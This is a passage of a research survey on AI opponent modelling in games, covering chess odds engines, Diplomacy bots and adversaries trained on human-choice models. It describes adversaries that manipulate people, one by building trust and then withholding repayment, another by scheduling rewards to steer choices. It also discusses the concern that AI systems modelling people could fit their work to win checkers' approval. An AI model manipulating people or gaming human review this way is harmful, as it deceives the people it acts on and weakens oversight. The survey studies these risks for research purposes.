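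A program that tests an exploit before relying on it warns its opponent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) analyses a player who tries a strategy in practice games and then decides whether to use it in the next game. However many practice games the strategy has won, the opponent may have changed since the last one. No stopping rule is reliable if the opponent can work out when practice will end, so the player has to choose that moment partly at random and keep it secret.

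Lyu and Xu prove that the number of practice games has to grow in proportion to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\Delta^2}$$

where $q$ is the chance of winning that the player wants, $\Delta$ is how far above $q$ the strategy starts, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of choosing a strategy that has already fallen below $q$. With a target of 60%, a starting advantage of ten percentage points and a permitted error of 5%, the formula gives 480 games, ignoring a constant factor. If the player could assume that the opponent never adapts, replacing $1/\varepsilon$ with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would reduce this to about 72. The advantage also has to survive the practice games, and many habits that people can notice would not last that long.

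### Training an adversary on a model of human choices

The guessing programs had to learn about each person during play. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, collected data from one group of people, trained a program to exploit a fixed imitation of them, and used the program on another group. Leela's odds networks also learn to exploit a fixed imitation of people.

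They began by fitting a small network to human choices in a psychological task. At each step, the network takes in the person's previous choice, the reward it brought and what is now on the screen. It updates an internal summary of the person's history and outputs a probability for each possible action. As with Maia, training raises the probability of the actions that people took.

The researchers then froze this network and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials. The adversary controlled the rewards or images that the simulated person received, and it scored whenever the simulated person produced the target behavior. In the final experiments, the fitted network tracked a real person's choices and passed a summary of them to the adversary, except in the key-pressing task, where the adversary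 received no information about the individual.

| Task | People in the training data | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's target |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Investing with a partner, adversary maximises its own earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a random partner |
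| Investing with a partner, adversary aims for equality | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random partner |

In the squares task, the adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't simply reward people for choosing its target. It rewarded the target early, until the person had settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person rarely saw them. The 70% is well above an even split, but Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare it with a group that received the same number of rewards in random order.

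In the key-pressing task, people had to press a key for common images but not for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the images, and it placed more of the rare ones towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The increase of 2.2 errors over 350 trials was small, but the adversary achieved it using only tendencies that people share.

The investment task is closer to an ordinary game. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and can give any part of them to a partner. The experimenter triples the gift, and the partner decides how much to return. The selfish adversary returned a lot in the early rounds to gain the person's trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one tried to equalise total earnings. For example, if the person invested ten units, it returned about 30% of the tripled 30, which left both players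 with roughly 20.

A model of human choices was more useful to the adversary than a general model of learning would have been. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, steered it to the target square 73% of the time, but steered the network fitted to people there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that network succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. Both cross-tests were simulations, but they suggest that people and the algorithm have different weaknesses.

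The fitted networks were tiny, with at most ten internal units. They represented whatever features of a person's history helped predict the next choice, such as a tendency to alternate after an unrewarded choice. Their training did not require them to represent the person's reasons for choosing or beliefs about whoever set the rewards.

The training data also contained no adversary. It came from people with a random partner, so it gives little evidence of how people behave once they suspect manipulation, and the network's predictions of that behavior may be wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues kept the networks small partly to limit such errors. In the squares task, the adversary reached 76% against the fitted network and 70% against people. The researchers suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain the drop, but the lack of an adversary in the training data could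 also have contributed.

### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

In the investment task, both players can gain if they cooperate. Diplomacy combines this kind of cooperation with competition between seven players on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Attacks often need support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can show their intentions only through their orders.

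Diplomacy has seven players, so an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player any particular result, and most programs have relied on records of human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to imitate human players on more than 150,000 of their games. A later program, SearchBot, added search to networks trained on human data.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA through self-play, without any human data. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium for the current turn and uses the result to train its networks, much as AlphaZero uses its search. In a two-player version of the game, it scored 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But a program trained specifically against DORA beat it about 90% of the time in that version.

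The results in the full game were very different. The table shows how one copy of a program scored against six copies of another. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%.

| One copy | Six copies | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A separately trained DORA | 7.5% |
| Self-play starting from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
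| Self-play starting from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly among programs based on human play, and those programs did even worse among copies of DORA. Two versions of DORA trained separately by the same method were also incompatible, probably because Diplomacy has many possible conventions. Two players who want to attack a third have to agree on which unit moves and which one supports it, and the support order has to match the move exactly. Either arrangement works if both players expect it. Self-play settles on one set of expectations, and nothing guides it towards the set that people use.

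Human data helped as a starting point, but self-play tends to move away from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues got the 36.3% result only by drawing candidate moves from the human-trained network throughout training and stopping early.

### Keeping close to human play

A larger team led by the same researcher found a more reliable way to keep the human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, introduced Diplodocus, which pays a penalty for departing from an imitation of people. If $\sigma$ is a player's strategy for the current turn, $h$ is the human-imitating network's and $u$ is the expected result, the player maximises

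$$u(\sigma,\sigma_{\text{others}}) - \lambda\sum_a \sigma(a)\log\frac{\sigma(a)}{h(a)}$$

The sum measures how far $\sigma$ is from $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' strategies are fixed and action $a$ has expected result $Q(a)$, the best choice is to play $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual one would raise the expected score by five percentage points.

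| $\lambda$ | Familiar action | Unusual action |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

A large $\lambda$ makes the system imitate human play, and a small one makes it choose the most profitable action. When two actions are equally good, the formula keeps the proportions in which humans choose them, even if $\lambda$ is small. This preserves conventions, since it often matters little which of two players supports the other as long as they agree.

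When planning a turn, Diplodocus models players as differing in how closely they follow the imitation policy. It draws each player's $\lambda$ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the model a mixture of opponent types like Donkers's. Diplodocus then chooses its own action with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, so it plays close to a best response to a varied group of human-like players. On the first turn it uses larger values to make its openings resemble human ones.

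The mixture also corrects a weakness of pure imitation. In several games, networks trained only to copy people play worse than the people they copy, so a best response to such a network depends partly on blunders that real players seldom make. Bakhtin's team trained such a best response, BRBot, for comparison.

### The tournament

The team organised 200 games, each with six people and one program. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage, so they had no financial reason to gang up with each other. The table gives the four programs' results among the 43 participants, human and machine, that played at least five games.

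| Program | Average score | Elo rank | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 50 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 50 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different values of $\lambda$. The tournament's standard errors are three or four percentage points, too large to establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. In separate games against a mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. These scores support the idea that a best response to pure imitation is too narrow, although most programs in that group used methods similar to Diplodocus's.

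Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version was better, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". All three criticised DORA's cooperation. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and made no allowance for players who attack out of spite.

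BRBot constantly offered to cooperate, but it made the offers to everyone, which one expert pointed out was equivalent to making no offer. Another thought it succeeded most often when its neighbours made severe mistakes. BRBot had learned to predict and exploit the responses of an imitation of human players, but it was less good at earning real people's trust.

In chess, a model of human play helps an engine mainly by predicting mistakes. In Diplomacy, it also predicts which alliances people will accept and which support orders they will give, and a program needs both predictions to do well. Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure how much of Diplodocus's score came from working with people and how much from exploiting their errors. The two are hard to separate because a player often needs one neighbour's help to gain from another's mistake.

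## Does winning against people require a model of how people think?

Some AI safety researchers would like powerful AI systems to do useful work without containing any model of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine a system that designs a city's transport network and people who check the design before it is built. A design that looks good to the checkers is probably good if the system contains no model of people. A system with such a model may have fitted the design to win their approval, which makes the approval weaker evidence. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of studying the subject.

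They also worry about manipulation, because a system that can predict what people will overlook could easily come to exploit it. But they accept that models of people are hard to avoid. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them, and on many tasks such a model may give the best results.

Games offer a small test of that last possibility. AlphaZero learned chess without any information about people. An odds engine plays the same game but can win only through its opponents' mistakes. If rewarding a program for such wins is enough to make it learn how people think, then a narrow task does not prevent a system from learning to model people. This comparison covers only part of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, which is mainly about models of what people want or approve of. Those models would not help an odds engine win.

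### What an engine can contain about its opponent

Suppose an engine sets a trap, and the only good reply is to move a knight backwards. People tend to overlook retreats, according to a book on "invisible" chess moves that Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, draw on. The engine could contain any of the following:

- the opponent's rating, which predicts how often the opponent goes wrong in general
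- the frequency of each human reply, such as a 50% chance that a person finds the retreat
- the fact that people often go wrong in this position, without a prediction of what they will play
- the cause, for example that people look at forward moves first, or that this player has ten seconds left
- this particular player's record of missing retreats

An engine can keep a record of one person's habits while containing almost nothing about people in general, as Shannon's guessing machine did.

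| Mechanism | Information about the opponent | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's static contempt | The opponent is weaker | The programmers or the user |
| Leela's contempt | A rating gap | The user or the tournament software |
| Reibman and Ballard's search | One number for fallibility | The user |
| Haworth's endgame defence | One number for fallibility, estimated for the individual | The opponent's moves |
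| Opponent-model search | The opponent's whole evaluation function | The programmers |
| Trappy minimax, and search-contempt with an ordinary network | Positions where a short search goes wrong | The program's own short searches |
| KataGo's unequal training | Positions that are hard for a player with less search | Games against a weaker copy |
| The adversary that beat KataGo | Blind spots of one program | Games against a frozen copy |
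| Leela's odds networks | Frequencies of human-like replies, and the results that follow | Games against imitations of people |
| Restricted and data-biased responses in poker | Frequencies of one opponent's actions | Observed hands |
| AlphaExploitem | One opponent's record of earlier hands | Practice against scripted players |
| Guessing programs | One person's habits | That person's choices |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries | Habits common to many people, usually with a summary of the individual's history | Earlier participants |
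| Diplodocus | Frequencies of human orders | Records of human games |

A network can predict human moves well and still be a poor guide to mistakes. Tarun Kumar S found that the Otter network predicts too few blunders, and attributes this to their rarity in the training data. A simpler explanation may be that the forecast uses only the most likely move. If people play the right move 60% of the time and each of four blunders 10% of the time, such a forecast will never contain a blunder, even if all five probabilities are exactly correct. An engine that sets traps needs the probabilities, so the match rates that researchers usually report don't fully measure how useful an imitation would be to it.

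None of the mechanisms in the table represents why people make mistakes. Networks that use the clock come closest, but a network can learn that blunders become more common below ten seconds without representing what it is like to hurry. The same goes for Allie, a network that processes a game as a sequence of moves. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it directly on records of human play to predict how long people think as well as what they play. Its predicted times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It also resigned in 86% of the positions where people had resigned, and in 0.1% of those where they had played on.

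In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) hand-code the reasons behind players' moves. Their program predicts opening moves by tracking the state of textbook plans, such as castling early or attacking the weak square next to Black's king. These plans are reasons for playing good moves, however, and an odds engine would need to model why people play bad ones.

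Information about the individual seems to add little on average. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), retraining Maia-2 on single players' games raised its mean accuracy by only 0.5%. Carlson used a stricter measure, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to the move the person played. Stockfish's evaluations reduced this penalty by 18.5% for the highest-rated players, and adding each player's style reduced it by another 1.8%. Leela's odds bots do not adapt to individuals, and by these figures they would gain little from doing so. But averages could hide a habit that matters a great deal, such as always choosing the same bad line in one opening.

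### The incentive to model people

Training rewards a program for its results. Whether it rewards a model of people depends on how much such a model could add. Let $H$ stand for the mixture of people the engine will face, and let $\sigma_w$ be the best strategy against a generic weaker player, such as a copy of the engine with less search. The incentive is then

$$I = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, H) - u(\sigma_w, H)$$

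Both terms are scores against people. If $I$ is close to zero, nothing specific to people is worth learning. If $I$ is large, training favours any change to the network that captures part of the difference, and a capable enough learner should eventually find one.

The knight retreat trap, an invented example, shows where a difference could come from. The engine's expected result is +0.5 if the opponent falls for the trap and −0.5 if the opponent finds the right reply. The engine could instead play a quiet move worth −0.1 against anyone.

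| Engine's move | Weaker copy goes wrong | Value against the copy | People go wrong | Value against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap refuted by a retreat | 30% | −0.2 | 50% | 0 |
| Trap refuted by a capture | 30% | −0.2 | 10% | −0.4 |
| Quiet move | – | −0.1 | – | −0.1 |

An engine tuned to the weaker copy plays the quiet move. One tuned to people sets the first trap and gains 0.1.

Nobody seems to have measured $I$ for chess. The gap of more than 300 Elo between Leela and Komodo Dragon at knight odds can't serve as an estimate, because Dragon was never tuned to weaker players and Leela had also learned to play a piece down. Wu thinks strong Go players would give large handicaps better than KataGo, which suggests that $I$ is substantial in Go. The only direct figure comes from Dezfouli and colleagues' simulations, where an adversary was 18 percentage points better at steering a simulated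 person when it had trained on that simulation instead of on a general learning algorithm. However, the simulated person only chose between two squares, a task very different from chess.

Even a large incentive would not determine what the program learns. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and that an observer could extract this model from the agent's choices. For an engine, a person's replies are part of the environment. If the theorem applied, a good odds engine would have to contain a model of those replies.

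But an odds engine has only one goal. To choose a move $a$ in position $s$, it needs the average result

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_b h(b \mid s,a)\,V(s,a,b)$$

where $h(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a person replies with $b$, and $V$ is the expected result after that reply. Only the total matters. The retreat trap is worth 0 when half of all people miss the retreat, but many other combinations of replies and results also add up to 0. A program that learns only from results therefore has to get the totals right and can ignore the separate terms. If the same engine also had to win a pawn on request, or reach a draw, or finish the game within 20 moves, it would need a different total for each goal. Together, these would reveal much more about how people reply.

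An engine that searches can use the separate terms more directly, because it has to choose which replies to explore. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that agents did better when they modeled the other player explicitly than when they treated that player as part of the environment. In the paper's tasks, however, the agent had to infer the other player's hidden goal. Chess players all have the same goal, so an engine has less to infer.

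### How much general difficulty explains

The incentive to model human thinking may be small because positions that are hard for a weak engine are usually hard for people too. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess endgames with at most six pieces, where tables of perfect play exist. They used 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top tournaments, and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the minimax value. Blunders became more common as the number of losing or drawing alternatives to the right move grew. Such measures of a position's difficulty predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or remaining time did.

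A program can count the bad replies without any data on people. Jansen's method for defending with a rook against a queen did almost exactly this. Anderson and colleagues compared general difficulty with rating and time, but their result doesn't show that difficulty is enough, because they did not test whether adding something specific to human thinking would improve the predictions.

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, found evidence that positions an engine rates as equal can still favour one side when people play them. Park took 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish rates within a tenth of a pawn of equality, and compared the results of millions of Lichess games with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points. To rule out chance, Park split the accounts into two separate groups. The imbalances in one group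 predicted those in the other, almost perfectly after correcting for noise. In 71 positions, the imbalance was at least five percentage points in both groups, which is worth about 50 rating points.

Park also tried six measures of sharpness based on Stockfish's analysis. Three differed modestly between the 71 positions and the rest, but they did not predict the size of the imbalance in ordinary positions. Some of the 71 are calm positions with no apparent tactics. These measures of general complexity therefore miss much of what people find hard.

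Preparation is another possible explanation. Players who choose an opening line have often studied it, and their opponents may not have. In the 71 positions, the side with the worse results took 67% longer over its move, which fits either explanation. The difference may not matter much for an engine, since positions that people have not prepared for are also worth aiming for. But knowing which openings people study is different from knowing how they think. Training against a weaker copy might also capture more of the difficulty than Park's six measures do, but nobody has compared them.

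### Where the human knowledge comes from

Leela's odds networks certainly contain information about how people reply, because their training targets include moves from a model that learned to imitate people from human games. The developers supplied this information, so its presence is not evidence that the pressure to win produced it.

The model of human play may also be incomplete. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked at 10,000 positions in which Maia 1900, one of the imitations used for the early odds networks, chose a different move from Leela. Maia chose more checks and captures, as people do, but it did not move backwards less often than Leela. They counted all backward moves, not just good retreats that a person would have missed, so Maia may still miss those retreats as people do. If it doesn't, training against Maia would not teach an odds network to set the retreat trap.

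One experiment would test whether the network inherits its model of people or discovers it. Developers could train an odds network on the same games, with only White's moves and the results as targets. If researchers could then recover Black's likely replies from the network's internal activity, and could not do so as well from the original network, the pressure to win would be the likely cause. For Kumar and Garrabrant's purposes, the model's origin hardly matters, since a model that the developers supplied is as easy to misuse as one that the network discovered.

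An engine can also predict replies without representing the person who makes them. Jiao and colleagues showed that Maia-2 still represents a threat internally when it predicts that a novice will ignore it. However, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) had found in *Maia-2* that Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was harder to recover from the network at low rating settings. So at those settings, Maia-2 apparently still represents the facts about individual pieces but represents the overall judgement that combines them less clearly. Novices may think in a similar way, but a network could do this simply because it improves the predictions. The opponent's rating also has little effect on Maia-2's predictions. Changing it altered at most 6% of the predicted moves, while changing the player's own rating altered up to 22%.

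Programs can learn about other players' aims without being told to. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), several simulated agents had to spread out so that each covered a different spot. The researchers could read the other agents' goals from an agent's hidden layers with a simple linear decoder. An agent's best move in this task depends on where the others are heading, so it needs to predict their goals. An odds engine needs to predict mistakes, and knowing their cause helps only in positions that the mistake frequencies don't cover.

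### Four possible tests

The simplest test is whether an odds network predicts human replies better than the network it was trained from. As a baseline, Tang and colleagues found that in normal chess, Leela's self-play networks matched about 44% of human moves and Maia-2 matched 53%. The strength of the Leela network made almost no difference. The test should use the networks without search, because *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that search made Maia's predictions worse. It should also compare the probabilities the networks give to blunders, for the reason Otter illustrates.

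The bots' million games on Lichess provide plenty of human replies from odds games, and a couple of thousand positions would be enough to detect a nine-point gap. The current networks would almost certainly pass the test because of how developers train them. Testing a network trained without Black's moves would be more informative.

A second test would compare opponents. If the odds engine exploits something specific to people, its advantage over a control engine should be larger against people than against programs of the same strength:

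$$D = (R_{\text{odds}} - R_{\text{control}})_{\text{people}} - (R_{\text{odds}} - R_{\text{control}})_{\text{programs}}$$

Here $R$ is a performance rating at the same handicap. The best control would be an engine trained against a weaker copy of itself, so that both engines had practised playing a piece down against fallible opponents. Detecting a $D$ of 50 Elo would take roughly 800 games in each of the four pairings. The programs should include several kinds of weak engine, since one with a short search and one that moves partly at random make different mistakes.

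Existing results only hint at the answer. Kaufman's impression is that the odds bots outperform ordinary engines by less when the opponent is a traditional engine than when it is an imitation of a person. Kaufman also reports that, in early results, the larger queen-odds network of December 2025 gained at least as much against people as against bots. But those bots were mostly imitations of people, so one would expect similar gains whether or not the network exploits specifically human mistakes.

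Researchers could also look inside the odds network for a signal of human difficulty. They would collect positions from odds games that have the same engine evaluation and the same number of bad replies, but different human error rates. They would then train a simple classifier to predict the error rate from the network's internal activity, and do the same with the original network. Only better predictions from the odds network would be evidence that it had learned such a signal, because ordinary chess knowledge may already include a rough idea of which moves are easy to see. Park's positions could provide the labels for normal chess, but the odds networks' additional training uses only games that start with a piece missing, so what they learned there might not show up in those positions.

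Examining what a chess engine computes seems technically feasible. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a 15-layer Leela network that processes each of the board's 64 squares separately, so researchers can look at what it computes about any one square.

Finding a signal would not prove that the engine uses it. The last test is to remove the signal, then play both people and programs of equal strength:

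| Score against people | Score against programs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The engine uses something specific to people |
| Falls | Falls by as much | The signal is part of general playing strength |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The signal is present but the engine does not rely on it |

Jiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Maia-2, but they amplified internal features associated with particular chess concepts instead of removing them. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 43%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16%. A removal test on an odds network would need the same control, because damaging any part of a network might make it play worse.

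### The nearest existing measurement

Nobody seems to have published any of these four tests for an odds network. The closest result comes from Shoresh and Loewenstein, who studied a chess team of Maia and a Leela network of about the same strength. When they preferred different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
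|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A stronger version of Stockfish as manager | 48% to 50% |
| A network trained on results | 54% |
| A program that could simulate both players and the opponent | 80% |

The trained network received only the position, not the two suggested moves. It started without the rules of chess and learned from game results which player to trust. It did better than Stockfish, even when Stockfish searched 15 plies deep. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that Stockfish evaluated each move as if a strong player would follow it up, but Maia and Leela often didn't play that well. An engine that assumes perfect replies from a human opponent makes a similar mistake.

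Measurements of the network's attention showed how heavily it weighted each square when it made its decision. It gave more weight to pieces under attack than to other pieces, so it had picked up something about how pieces move. But it gave no more weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves than to those of random legal moves. The measurements showed no sign that it was predicting what either player would do.

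This fits the argument that a program rewarded for results can learn where a human-like player does well or badly without learning which moves that player will make. But it is weak evidence about odds engines, because the human-like player was a teammate and an imitation, and the network had to choose a player rather than a move. Shoresh and Loewenstein also averaged attention over all the network's layers, which could hide a prediction made in one small part. A classifier trained to recover Maia's move from the network's internal activity would have been a stricter check.
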